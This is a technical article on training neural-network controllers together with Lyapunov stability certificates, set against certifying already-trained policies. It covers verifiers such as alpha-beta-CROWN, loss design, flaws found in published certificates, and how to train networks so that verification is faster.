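# Jointly training neural controllers with Lyapunov certificates, or certifying policies already trained

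## Stability, Lyapunov functions and the two problems

A controller is a rule that turns the state of a system into a command, such as the torque on a robot's joint, the thrust of a drone's rotors or the steering angle of a car. Engineers have traditionally written these rules as formulas simple enough to analyse. Many now train neural networks instead, either by imitation of an expert or by reinforcement learning, in which the network learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. These networks can perform very well, but Kushwaha and Biron (2026) point out in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* that reinforcement learning does not guarantee that the system will be stable under the resulting controller.

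A Lyapunov function can supply that guarantee. In 1892 the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published the idea that if some quantity falls at every moment until the system reaches its target, as the energy of a pendulum falls under friction, then the system must end up at the target. The two main ways to obtain such a function for a neural controller are to train the controller and the function together, or to take a finished controller and search for a function that fits it. These are different problems, although they look nearly the same on paper and often share software.

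### Plant, controller and closed loop

Control engineers call the system under control the plant. In discrete time, where the clock advances in steps, a plant has the form

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)),

where x is the state (a list of numbers such as positions and velocities) and u is the control input. A controller, or policy, is a function π that sets u(t) = π(x(t)). Plant and controller together form the closed loop, x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))), which runs by itself once it has a starting state. This assumes that the controller sees the whole state; where the sensors show only part of it, an observer has to estimate the rest.

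An equilibrium is a state that the closed loop stays in once it gets there. For a drone, this might be hovering at a fixed point. For convenience, we shift the coordinates so that the equilibrium is at x = 0.

The smallest interesting plant has a single number as its state:

x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t).

Without control, the plant x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) doubles its distance from zero at every step, so a start at 0.01 is past 10 after ten steps. The controller u = −1.5x gives x(t+1) = 0.5x(t), which halves the state at every step instead. More generally, u = Kx multiplies the state by 2 + K at each step. The closed loop is stable exactly when that multiplier is between −1 and 1, so K must be between −3 and −1. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025) use the same plant as a test case in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*.

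Real actuators have limits, so suppose that |u| can be at most 1. From x = 1, the best available input is −1, which leads back to x = 1. From x = 1.1, applying the same input repeatedly leads to 1.2, then 1.4, then 1.8. No controller, neural or otherwise, can drive the state to the origin from a start where |x| is 1 or more.

### Stability and the region of attraction

*Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) defines an equilibrium as stable if, for every distance ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that every trajectory starting within δ of the equilibrium stays within ε of it forever. The equilibrium is asymptotically stable if trajectories that start close enough also converge to it. Convergence alone is not enough because it does not limit how far a trajectory strays first, so a drone whose trajectories all converge to its hover point could still swing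 wide enough to hit a wall.

The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the closed loop converges to the equilibrium. With u = −1.5x and no limit on the control, the region is the whole line. If the controller must clip its output to the range from −1 to 1, the region shrinks to |x| < 1, which by the argument above is the largest region any controller could achieve under that limit. For most plants nobody can write the region of attraction down exactly, so engineers instead prove that some smaller set, called the certified region, lies inside it.

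### Why a falling function proves convergence

Let S be a bounded set of states around the equilibrium, and suppose that S is invariant: a trajectory that starts in S never leaves it. A continuous function V is a Lyapunov function on S if

- V(0) = 0,
- V(x) > 0 for every other x in S,
- V(x(t+1)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x(t)) for every x(t) in S, with a fixed decrease rate κ between 0 and 1.

Convergence follows from the last condition, which applies at every step because the trajectory stays in S. After t steps, V is therefore at most (1 − κ)^t times its starting value, a bound that goes to zero. Outside any small ball around the equilibrium, V stays above some positive number, so the state must eventually enter the ball and remain there. Since this holds for every such ball, the state converges to the equilibrium. Bof and colleagues prove a version without κ, which requires only that V strictly decrease.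 They argue that if V settled at some level c > 0, the state would stay in a closed band away from zero, where each step lowers V by at least some fixed positive amount. V would then fall below c, contradicting the assumption.

For the halving plant V = x² works: each step cuts V to a quarter, so κ = 0.75.

Nothing in this argument works without invariance, and a decrease in V does not secure it by itself. Take V = x² + 100y² in two dimensions and check the decrease only on the square where |x| and |y| are at most 1. A step from (0, 1) to (5, 0) reduces V from 100 to 25, and yet it leaves the square for a place where nobody has checked anything. The usual remedy combines a box B with a sublevel set, the set of states where V lies below a chosen value ρ. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, take S to be the part of B where V(x)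 < ρ, and require of every state x in B that

- either V(x) ≥ ρ, so that x lies outside S and does not matter,
- or V falls by at least the factor 1 − κ in the next step, and the next state is still in B.

From a state in S, the system then moves to a state in B with a lower V, which is also in S. So S is invariant, and the theorem applies.

An older method, which Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) still follow in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, requires the decrease condition to hold on the entire box. It then picks ρ below the smallest value of V among states just outside the box that a single step could reach. This is sound but can certify a smaller region than necessary. Yang and colleagues give an example in which an entire square qualifies as a certified region, while the largest sublevel set that fits inside it is a disc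 with 79% of the area.

For the scalar plant with clipped input, a faster decrease (larger κ) can be certified only on a smaller region. The controller u = −1.5x stays within the input limit for |x| up to 2/3, where κ = 0.75. Beyond that the input is clipped and the decrease weakens, so κ can be only about 0.21 on |x| < 0.9 and about 0.02 on |x| < 0.99. No positive κ works for all of |x| < 1, even though every trajectory that starts there converges.

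For a linear closed loop x(t+1) = Ax(t), finding a Lyapunov function V is routine. V can be the quadratic form xᵀPx, where P solves AᵀPA − P = −Q for any positive definite matrix Q, and a positive definite solution exists exactly when the closed loop is stable. A neural network makes the closed loop nonlinear, so the linear method proves stability only in some neighbourhood of the equilibrium, which may be tiny. Bof and colleagues also prove a converse result. If the closed-loop map is continuously differentiable and trajectories that start near the equilibrium converge to it exponentially, then a Lyapunov function exists there. They construct it by summing the squared distance from the equilibrium over the next N steps. This construction has limited practical use because it requires knowing that the trajectories converge. For a stable neural controller, the hard part is usually finding a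 V that a computer can check.

### Why testing many states is not a proof

The decrease condition must hold at each of the infinitely many states in a region. Suppose a network reproduces u = −1.5x, clipped to the limit, everywhere except between 0.3000 and 0.3001, where its output jumps to +1. A state in that interval goes to 1.6 in one step, and no permitted input can bring it back from there. Ten thousand random test states between −1 and 1 would all miss the interval about 60% of the time. Covering the region gets harder with more dimensions. The planar quadrotor that Yang and colleagues control has six state variables, so a grid with a hundred values for each has a trillion points and still leaves gaps.

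Ledesma Martin and Pauli also note that when the training loss reaches zero, the conditions hold on the training samples, but the rest of the domain still needs verification. Searching for violations by following the gradient towards the worst states finds far more than random sampling does, but it can also miss some. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the competition included a benchmark with deliberately hidden violations that such searches struggle to find.

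Sampling can support a weaker kind of claim. *SCORE* (Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa, 2026) fits a statistical model to the worst values found by many randomised searches and uses it to estimate how bad the true worst case could be. The paper applies this method to a system with 500 state variables at a nominal confidence of 99.99%, and reports that exact methods typically fail beyond about 20 variables. The confidence figure depends on the searches having explored the state space well enough, which in general nobody can confirm from the samples. The paper therefore calls the result a conditional certificate.

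### What a verifier does

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a condition for every state in a box. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, appears repeatedly in this field. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain its use for control in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. α,β-CROWN treats the plant, controller and Lyapunov function as one long chain of elementary operations and computes guaranteed bounds on the final result (bound propagation). If the bounds are too loose to show whether the condition holds, it splits the box and tries again on each piece (branch-and-bound).

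For the halving plant, we can prove by hand that V(x) − V(x(t+1)) is positive for all x between 0.4 and 0.6. Over that interval, 2x lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and u = −1.5x lies between −0.9 and −0.6. Their sum, the next state, therefore lies between −0.1 and 0.6, so its square is at most 0.36. The square of x is at least 0.16. This gives a lower bound on the difference of 0.16 − 0.36 = −0.20, which is too low to prove the claim, although the true difference is never below 0.12. Splitting the interval in half gives tighter bounds. On the upper half, from 0.5 to 0.6, the same arithmetic gives a lower bound of about 0.05, which is enough. On the lower half it gives exactly zero, which is not, but splitting that half again gives a positive bound on both quarters.

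The first attempt failed because interval arithmetic treated 2x and −1.5x as independent, though both depend on the same x. α,β-CROWN avoids much of this loss of precision by using straight-line bounds in x instead of plain intervals, and here it would immediately find 2x − 1.5x = 0.5x. It still loses some precision on curved or kinked operations. Li and colleagues report that the program can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor.

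A verification attempt ends as verified, falsified (with a violating state as evidence) or unknown. Bound propagation alone is sound but incomplete, in the terms used by *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026). It never verifies a false property, but it may fail to verify a true one. Branch-and-bound would eventually settle the question, but in practice it runs under a time limit. An unknown result therefore gives little information about the controller, which may be stable.

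The decrease in V is hard to verify near the equilibrium, because it shrinks to zero there and the bounds must become ever tighter. With the interval arithmetic above, each piece has to end below 1.25 times its starting value, so no finite number of pieces reaches zero. Ledesma Martin and Pauli exclude a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium from the verification and acknowledge that this does not establish asymptotic stability. Zanotta and colleagues assume a separate local proof for the innermost set.

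Even a verified result depends on the verifier being correct. Verifiers can contain bugs, which is why the competition includes problems with known answers, and awards 10 points for a correct verdict but deducts 150 for a wrong one. Many verification algorithms also assume exact arithmetic, while networks run on rounded numbers. Finally, the proof applies only to f, the mathematical model of the plant, so it does not cover a real drone that is heavier than the modeled one.

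### The two problems

Fixed-policy certification is the task of finding a function V and a level ρ that satisfy the conditions above for a given plant f, box B and controller π, without changing π's parameters. Long and colleagues pose the problem this way for reinforcement learning policies. These policies choose their inputs partly at random during training, but afterwards π always returns the most likely input, so it is a deterministic function.

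Joint training starts from the plant, the box and the input limits. Yang and colleagues state it as an optimisation: over all V and π, with κ fixed in advance, maximise the volume of the certified region S subject to the same conditions. They clip the network's output to the permitted range, so that the proof takes the limits into account. (A related approach looks first for a control Lyapunov function, which some permitted input can decrease at every state, and computes the controller from it.)

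Joint training has more freedom because it can change the controller as well as V. Any pair that solves the fixed-policy problem is also a candidate for the joint one, so the best certified region over all controllers is at least as large as the best for a given controller, although an actual training run may fall short of that optimum. Joint training can also adjust the controller when the proof is difficult. In fixed-policy certification, only V can change, and when the search fails it may be unclear whether the controller is unstable, the chosen form of V is too simple, or the verifier ran out of time.

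But the freedom to change the controller means that joint training answers a different question from certifying an existing policy. Suppose the controller in service is u = −0.5x. The closed loop is then x(t+1) = 1.5x(t), which diverges from every starting point except zero, so it has no Lyapunov function. Joint training on the same plant could return u = −1.5x with V = x² and a valid proof of stability, but that proof would not apply to the controller in service.

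Designers who can still choose a controller will mostly want joint training, since any stable controller with a large certified region and acceptable performance would suit them. Fixed-policy certification is for people responsible for an existing controller, such as the operator of a machine whose policy took months to train, a buyer who receives a network from a supplier, or an assessor who must decide whether that network may run.

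## Training the controller and its Lyapunov function together

Joint training can start from a controller that does not work at all. Take the scalar plant x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) again, without its input limit, and let the controller be u = −kx with k = 0.8. The state grows by a factor of 1.2 at every step, so no Lyapunov function exists, and a certifier that may not change k can only fail. Joint training may change k. With V = x² and a decrease rate of κ = 0.1, V should shrink to at most 0.9 of its value in each step. A state x misses this target by

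V(x(t+1)) − 0.9V(x(t)) = ((2 − k)² − 0.9)x²,

which is 0.54x² at k = 0.8. The derivative of this violation with respect to k is −2(2 − k)x². It is negative, so a larger k gives a smaller violation. Gradient descent on the average violation over all x between −1 and 1, with a step size of 0.1, moves k from 0.8 to 0.88, 0.95, 1.02 and 1.09. The violation reaches zero at about k = 1.05, where the state shrinks by 5% per step, so the fourth update ends with a stable controller and a valid certificate. Training stops there. It does not go on to k = 2, which would bring the state to zero in a single step, because the loss measures only whether the proof works.

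In this example only the controller had to change. With more state variables, the shape of V matters too. Suppose the closed loop is x₁(t+1) = 0.5x₁(t) + 2x₂(t), x₂(t+1) = 0.5x₂(t). It is stable, but the step from (0, 1) to (2, 0.5) raises V = x₁² + x₂² from 1 to 4.25. A different controller might weaken the effect of x₂ on x₁. Changing V to x₁² + 10x₂² also works, since it falls from 10 to 6.5 on the same step and decreases from every state except the origin. Joint training differentiates the violation with respect to the parameters of both the controller and V, and adjusts them together.

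The states where a proof attempt fails can therefore help repair both the controller and V, which is the main argument for training them together.

### From SMT solvers to mixed-integer programs

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, set up the loop that most later work follows. A learner adjusts V and the controller on a set of sampled states, and a falsifier then looks for states that violate the conditions and adds them to the set. Their plants run in continuous time, where the decrease condition applies to V̇, the rate of change of V along a trajectory. The learner minimises the average over the samples of

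max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, V̇(x)) + V(0)²,

in which each term is zero when the corresponding Lyapunov condition holds.

The falsifier is dReal, an SMT solver (a program that decides whether any numbers satisfy a given logical formula). Chang and colleagues give it the negation of the Lyapunov conditions, leaving out a small ball around the equilibrium for numerical reasons. If dReal finds that no state satisfies the negation, the conditions hold everywhere else in the region. Otherwise, it returns a state to add to the training set. This state may be a false alarm, because dReal works with a small tolerance, but a false alarm only adds a sample. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) traces the loop back to software synthesis and says that pairing an imprecise learner with a formal verifier is unintuitive but works on a wide range of problems.

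For an inverted pendulum, Chang and colleagues proved that the Lyapunov conditions hold on a disc of radius 6 in the plane of angle and angular velocity. The older sum-of-squares method, which searches for polynomial Lyapunov functions, gave an ellipse with diameters of 1.75 and 1.2. But the controllers in these experiments were almost always linear, so the Lyapunov function V was usually the only real neural network.

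Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, made the controller a neural network too. They used leaky ReLU networks, whose neurons are linear on either side of zero. With a binary variable for each neuron to indicate which side it is on, the whole network can be written as a set of linear constraints. A mixed-integer solver can then search a box of states for the one that most violates the Lyapunov conditions. The plant must also be piecewise linear, so Dai and colleagues first trained a third network to approximate it.

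Dai and colleagues tried two ways of using the solver's answers. The first adds the violating states to a training set, as Chang and colleagues do. The second differentiates the worst violation with respect to the parameters, without a training set. On the pendulum, the first method took 8 seconds on average and the second took 224. On a planar quadrotor with six state variables, both took about 16 minutes. On a three-dimensional quadrotor with 12 state variables, the first had not finished after five days, while the second took 66 hours. Dai and colleagues suspect that the first method overfits in high dimensions, so that removing the violations at the recorded states creates new ones elsewhere.

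In 10,000 simulations of the planar quadrotor, the jointly trained controller reached the hover point 9,996 times, compared with 8,078 for a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), the standard controller for linear systems. Much of the gap comes from the thrust limits, which joint training accounts for but LQR design does not. But the proof covers only the network that approximates the plant's dynamics. For the three-dimensional quadrotor, an accurate network would have been too large for the solver, and the Lyapunov function V sometimes rose along trajectories simulated with the original equations, although the drone still reached its target.

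In *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, Wu, Clark and colleagues (2023) removed the need for an imitation of the plant. They divided the state space into cells and enclosed the true equations of motion in each cell between two linear functions, which a mixed-integer solver can handle. If the solver returned a false counterexample, they split the cell to tighten the bounds. They also used the solver much less, because they found most counterexamples with a gradient search, which needs far less computation, and ran the solver only after that search had finished. This took an average of 8 seconds for the pendulum, compared with more than 300 when the solver found all the counterexamples.

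### The method of Yang and colleagues

Yang and colleagues removed the verifier from the training loop. Their method also covers plants whose sensors measure only part of the state, but it is simplest when the controller receives the full state.

The controller is a neural network φ with a correction:

π(x) = clip(φ(x) − φ(x\*) + u\*).

Here x\* is the target state, u\* is the input that holds the plant there (for a hovering drone, the thrust that balances its weight), and "clip" cuts the result off at the input limits. The controller outputs exactly u\* at x\*, whatever the weights of φ. Dai and colleagues used the same construction. Without it, even a small error in the controller's output at the target rules out a proof. If a network for the scalar plant computes u = −1.5x + 0.01, the closed loop settles at 0.02 instead of 0. From 0, the state moves to 0.01, which increases every V that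 is zero at the target and positive elsewhere.

The form of V also satisfies some of the conditions automatically. With the target at the origin, V can be the quadratic function V(x) = xᵀ(εI + RᵀR)x, where ε is a small positive constant and R is a trainable matrix. This function is zero at the target and positive everywhere else for any R. Alternatively, V can be the absolute value of a neural network's output, shifted to be zero at the target, plus a similar positive term. In both cases, training only has to enforce the decrease condition and keep the state in the box.

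A neural V can fit more complicated regions than a quadratic one, but a quadratic V often does well, perhaps because the controller can adapt to it. Yang and colleagues used a quadratic V for their quadrotor. Ledesma Martin and Pauli compared several forms in joint training. On the pendulum, their best neural V certified an area of 132 on average, against 60 for a quadratic one. On a path-tracking car, the quadratic V certified a larger area than the neural one, 56 against 24, once they extended verification beyond the training box.

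Neural Lyapunov functions can also have flat spots, where the gradient of V is zero. In continuous time, V̇ is this gradient multiplied by the velocity of the state, so V̇ is zero at a flat spot whatever the controller does, and the decrease condition fails there unless the flat spot is the target. *PolarNet* (2026) therefore proposes a network that can have only one flat spot.

The decrease condition applies only inside the sublevel set where V(x) < ρ. To train on it, Yang and colleagues need a single number that says how badly a state violates it. Write x⁺ for the next state and let

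F(x) = V(x⁺) − (1 − κ)V(x),

which is positive if V falls too slowly. Let H(x⁺) measure how far the next state lies outside the box, so that it is zero inside. The violation at x is

L(x) = max(0, min(max(0, F(x)) + c₀H(x⁺), ρ − V(x))),

where c₀ is a positive weight. The first quantity in the minimum is positive if V falls too slowly or the next state leaves the box. The second is positive if x lies inside the sublevel set. L is positive only when both are.

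The scalar plant with the input limit |u| ≤ 1 shows why the second quantity helps. Let the box be |x| ≤ 1.2 and V = x². At x = 1.1, even the best permitted input moves the state away from zero, so no controller can make V decrease there. If the decrease condition covers the whole box, x = 1.1 will remain a counterexample however long training continues. With ρ = 0.8, x = 1.1 lies outside the sublevel set, so L is zero there, and the clipped controller u = −1.5x satisfies the condition at every state inside the set.

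There are now two ways to remove a violation. Training can make V fall faster, or it can raise V(x) above ρ, which drops the state from the certified region. The second is easy, and training on L alone could shrink the region to almost nothing. Yang and colleagues therefore pick a number of candidate states that they want in the region and add the loss term

Σ max(0, V(xᵢ)/ρ − 1),

which is zero when every candidate xᵢ lies inside. The candidates have to be spread evenly, or they pull the region in conflicting directions. At first they all lie on one level set of the quadratic Lyapunov function that belongs to an LQR controller. Later ones lie slightly outside the current region. A further term penalises large weights, which keeps the networks from changing too steeply and makes the final verification easier.

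Each round of training then has three steps.

1. Sample points on the edge of the box and follow the gradient of V downhill to estimate its smallest value there. Set ρ to that value times a factor γ greater than 1, so that the sublevel set can extend past the box.
2. Sample states inside the box, follow the gradient of L uphill, and clip each state back into the box whenever it leaves. Add the resulting states to the training set.
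3. Update the parameters of the controller and V by gradient descent on the total loss.

Yang and colleagues begin training on a small box and gradually enlarge it. A round in which step 2 finds no violations suggests that the computationally demanding check may be worth running, but it is not a proof.

That check runs after training and uses α,β-CROWN. If the conditions hold for some ρ, they also hold for every smaller ρ, because the smaller sublevel set lies inside the larger one. Bisection can therefore find the largest provable level. Starting from the level used in training, Yang and colleagues multiply ρ by a fixed factor until verification fails, or divide by it until verification succeeds. They then repeatedly test the midpoint between the largest verified level and the smallest failed one. Verification took 33 seconds for the pendulum, 39 seconds for a path-tracking car and 1.1 hours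 for the planar quadrotor.

### From the disc to the square

In Yang and colleagues' example of the disc and the square, the certified region grows while the controller and V stay the same. The plant has two state variables and the dynamics x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.1u(t). The controller is u = −x, the Lyapunov function is V = x₁² + x₂², κ is 0.1, and the box is the square where both variables lie between −1 and 1. Each step multiplies the state by 0.9 and therefore V by 0.81, which is below the required 0.9. So the decrease condition holds on the whole square, and no step leaves it.

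The older method certifies the largest sublevel set that fits inside the box. V equals 1 at the middle of each side, so the level can be at most 1 and the region is the unit disc, with an area of 3.14. The state (0.9, 0.9) lies outside this disc because V is 1.62 there, although the next state is (0.81, 0.81) and the trajectory converges. The newer method certifies the part of the box where V < ρ, and ρ may exceed 1. At ρ = 1.5, this region is the part of a disc of radius 1.22 that lies inside the box, with an area of about 3.85. V is 2 at the corners, so any ρ above 2 certifies the whole box, with an area of 4.

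The 27% gain is modest but grows quickly with the number of state variables. For the same plant with six variables, the unit ball fills only 8% of the box, so the newer method would certify a region twelve times as large.

Yang and colleagues also applied their verification to networks already trained with Wu and colleagues' method. For the pendulum and the path-tracking car, they certified a larger region with the same networks. For the cart-pole, a system with four state variables in which a cart balances a pole, verification took 129 seconds instead of 448.

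### The planar quadrotor

The planar quadrotor is a stronger test because the condition has to guide training as well as verification. The box allowed tilts of up to 90 degrees and velocities of up to 4 in each direction. When Yang and colleagues imposed the decrease condition on the whole box, the gradient search kept finding counterexamples, and training never produced a controller worth trying to verify. When they imposed it only on the sublevel set, they obtained a controller and verified it. In the two-dimensional slices they plot, its certified region is larger than that of an LQR controller with clipped output.

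They attribute the failure to the size of the box, which may include states that no controller can be proved to stabilise, as happens at x = 1.1 in the scalar example. This is plausible, but the experiment does not show that the older condition is impossible to meet there. Dai and colleagues had verified that condition for a planar quadrotor on almost the same box in 2021, after about a day of computation, although their proof covered a neural network model of the quadrotor. It is safer to conclude that the older condition made training much harder.

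Some researchers still use the older condition, at least at first. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026), which trains controllers for plants with varying parameters, first looks for a controller and a V that satisfy the decrease condition over the whole region of interest. It then refines both with a loss based on the sublevel set.

Formal proofs get much harder as the number of state variables grows. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained controllers and Lyapunov functions together for continuous-time plants with up to 12 state variables. The regions of attraction they estimate are at least five times as large as those of earlier methods, and more than 100,000 times as large for the planar quadrotor. They have a formal proof for the cart-pole, which took 21 hours with α,β-CROWN. For their plants with six state variables,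 the evidence of convergence is a gradient search that found no counterexamples. For the 12-variable quadrotor, the evidence is over a million simulated trajectories, all of which converged.

### Errors in published certificates

Later authors have found mistakes in several published certificates. Wu and colleagues had reported the first provably stable controller for PVTOL, a model of an aircraft that takes off vertically, with six state variables. They meant to check every state in the box except those very close to the target, where all six variables are below 0.1 in absolute value. Those states make up a millionth of the box. The mathematics was sound, but Yang and colleagues discovered that the code took the smallest of the six absolute values instead of the largest, so it skipped every state where at least one variable was below 0.1, which is 47% of the box. Wu and colleagues corrected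 the code in December 2023, but Yang and colleagues found that the corrected version could not finish training on PVTOL.

Wu and colleagues had themselves pointed out a gap in a common way of choosing ρ, which is to set it to the smallest value of V on the edge of the box, as Dai and colleagues did. That is enough in continuous time, where a trajectory has to cross the edge to get out, but in discrete time a single step can jump over the edge to a state where V is low. Ledesma Martin and Pauli adopted Wu and colleagues' safer choice of ρ, which is based on the states just outside the box.

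Another mistake is to train a controller that does not keep the system at its target. Li and colleagues examined the code that Chang and colleagues released for a car following a circular path. Such a car has to keep its wheels turned even when it is on the path, but the controller had no constant term and steered straight ahead there. The target was therefore not an equilibrium, and the guarantee of convergence to it was invalid. Li and colleagues found the same fault in controllers that Jiarui Wang and Mahyar Fazlyab had released with a 2024 method. One was for a double integrator, which behaves like a cart on a frictionless track. At the target, its output was 0.3733 instead of 0, so a cart at rest there would have accelerated away.

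Many of these methods leave out a small ball around the target, which can hide this kind of error. With u = −1.5x + 0.01 on the scalar plant, V = x² fails to decrease only for x between about −0.007 and 0.02. A verifier that skips |x| < 0.05 would report no violation, although the system settles at the wrong point. For this reason, Wu and colleagues claim convergence only to a small ball around the target and require the controller's output at the target to be close to the correct value.

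Subtracting φ(x\*) and adding u\* makes the target an equilibrium, but does not make it stable. Pauli and Barreau (2026), in *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates*, ensure stability near the target for plants without input limits by adding a learned correction to a linear controller that stabilises the plant there. The correction shrinks with the square of the distance from the target, so the linear part dominates close to it and the closed loop is stable there for any network weights. Farther away, the decrease condition still needs a check after training.

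### A known model and a good start

Joint training requires a model of the plant, f. Gradient descent differentiates through f to compute how a change in the controller affects the next value of V, and the verifier needs f as well. Reinforcement learning can instead work with a simulator or machine whose equations nobody has written down.

If the plant's equations are unknown, one option is to learn them first. *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022) trains a network to predict the plant's motion from samples, then trains the controller and V on that network. To make the proof hold for the real plant, it bounds the prediction error at states between the samples and requires V to decrease enough to offset that error. The bound depends on how fast the plant's behaviour can change between samples, which cannot be determined from the samples alone.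 It also becomes loose when the samples are far apart, as they will be in high dimensions. According to Yang and colleagues, the method handled only plants with two state variables. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) also works from measured data and reports a certified controller that holds an iron ball at a chosen height, a problem with three state variables.

The success of joint training also depends on the controller's initial weights. The scalar example had only one parameter, and its gradient always pointed in the right direction. A neural controller with random weights usually makes the closed loop unstable in large parts of the box, and counterexamples can appear faster than training removes them. Chang and colleagues started from an LQR controller because random initialization rarely led to a good controller. Ledesma Martin and Pauli report that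 training from random weights often fails to converge. They first train the controller to imitate an LQR, then fit V to that controller, and then train the two together.

A small initial box can sometimes replace a good initial controller. For the pendulum, Dai and colleagues started from arbitrary weights on a small box and reused each solution as the start for a larger one. This may not be enough for harder plants. Li and colleagues tried counterexample-guided training alone, also with a growing box, on the cart-pole and the planar quadrotor. It failed on both, and the resulting controllers did not pass a test on simulated trajectories. After an earlier training stage produced a roughly working controller and V, the same procedure succeeded in every run. Success meant a formal proof for the cart-pole and, for the quadrotor, a gradient search that found no counterexamples.

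Even an established method can fail because of the random seed alone. Li and colleagues ran the method of Yang and colleagues five times on each of several plants, as a baseline for their own method. It succeeded every time on path tracking and on a pendulum with a strong motor, but only three times out of five on the double integrator and on a pendulum with a weak motor. Other seeds succeeded on the same plants, so a certifiable controller can exist even when a run fails to find one.

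## Training controllers so that verification is fast

The planar quadrotor controller of Yang and colleagues takes about eight minutes to train and more than an hour to verify, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*. Training evaluates the networks at individual states, which is quick and exact. Verification needs guaranteed bounds over whole regions, and these can be very loose even when the controller behaves well at every state. A controller can therefore be stable, have no counterexamples, and still take too long to verify.

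### Why the bounds are loose

Many neural controllers use ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Over a region where the input keeps one sign, a straight line represents the ReLU exactly. If the input can take either sign, α,β-CROWN encloses the ReLU between two straight lines. As Li and colleagues explain, the upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the input range, and the lower line passes through zero with any slope between 0 and 1. The gap between the lines makes the resulting bounds less precise.

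A small network for the plant x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t) shows how large the loss can be. Let the controller be

u = w·ReLU(x − 0.5) − w·ReLU(0.5 − x) − (1.5 + w)·ReLU(x + 1) + 1.5(1 + w).

For every x between −1 and 1, this equals −1.5x regardless of w, because the first two terms add up to w(x − 0.5), which the rest cancels. The closed loop is therefore the halving plant again, with V = x² as its Lyapunov function.

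Now take w = 10 and the states between 0.4 and 0.6. The first two ReLUs each output between 0 and 0.1, and the third outputs between 1.4 and 1.6. Combining the extremes of these ranges bounds u between −2.9 and 1.4, although its true range is −0.9 to −0.6. Straight-line bounds are tighter because the third ReLU is decided and adds no error. But the other two are undecided, and even with the best slopes the bounds only place u within 0.5 of −1.5x. At x = 0.6 these bounds allow a next state as high as 0.8, so the verifier cannot rule out that V rises.

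With w = 1, the same calculation places u within 0.05 of −1.5x. The next state lies between 0.15 and 0.35, and the proof succeeds without splitting. Both networks compute the same controller on these states.

For w = 10, one cut at x = 0.5 would fix each ReLU as on or off within each piece and remove the error. Larger networks have many kinks where a ReLU switches, and with several state variables the kinks run through the box at an angle, so no single cut isolates them. The verifier has to shrink the pieces until the weights multiplied by the width of a piece are small. Weights ten times as large may need pieces a tenth as wide, which with six state variables can mean a million times as many pieces.

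Extra layers make this worse. In the interval rule that Ledesma Martin and Pauli give for one layer, the centre of the interval passes through the layer as an ordinary input would, but the half-width is multiplied by the absolute values of the weights, so positive and negative weights that cancel in the output both add to the width. Wider intervals leave more ReLUs undecided in the next layer. A mixed-integer solver needs a binary variable for each undecided ReLU, and each variable can double the number of cases.

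### Smaller weights and smaller networks

The idea of training networks to be easy to verify came from image classification. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) wanted to prove that small changes to an image of a handwritten digit could not change the network's answer. For a network trained only to resist such changes, their solver proved this for 19% of images, with a limit of an hour per image and an average time of 2,970 seconds. When they added a penalty on the absolute size of the weights during training, the solver succeeded on 82% of images, with a limit of two minutes and an average time of 22 seconds. The classifier's ordinary accuracy fell only from 99.17% to 99.00%.

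Xiao and colleagues also penalised undecided ReLUs directly. If l and h are the lower and upper limits on a neuron's input, their penalty is −tanh(1 + l·h), which is low when both limits are far from zero on the same side. This made verification another 4 to 13 times faster. They say a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them undecided, is probably much easier to verify than one with 200 ReLUs, all undecided.

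The weight penalty that Yang and colleagues use for controllers works the same way. In the example above, it would push w down, since a smaller w leaves the controller unchanged. Yang and colleagues also keep the networks small. In the version that Shi and colleagues adopt, each hidden layer of the controller has only eight neurons.

A penalty discourages steep networks but does not rule them out. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) instead fix a limit on steepness in advance. They build the controller and V from layers that cannot stretch distances, then scale the result, so that the output changes by at most a chosen multiple of the distance the state moves. This also limits the second and third derivatives of V, and their verifier uses those limits to compute tighter bounds than straight lines allow.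 They tested the method in simulation on six plants, including the planar quadrotor, with disturbances such as unmodelled forces.

However, such networks can represent fewer functions. Multiplying a Lyapunov function by a positive constant gives another one, so Wei and colleagues argue that this matters little for V. But scaling V down also shrinks its decrease in proportion, so scaling alone does not make the proof easier. The limit does restrict the controller, which sometimes has to react sharply to a small change in the state. Wei and colleagues suggest allowing the controller a larger factor, but this loosens the bounds again.

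### Lyapunov functions with built-in structure

Another way to reduce the work is to leave the verifier fewer conditions to check. If V is a plain neural network shifted to be zero at the target, Ledesma Martin and Pauli have to solve two optimisation problems for every cell of the box, one to show that V is positive and one to show that it decreases. They compare this with networks that are positive by construction. The most successful of these, the PLNet, has the form

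V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖²,

where G is a network built so that it stretches every distance by at least a factor μ and at most a factor ν. V then lies between μ²‖x‖²/2 and ν²‖x‖²/2 for any weights. Only the decrease condition remains.

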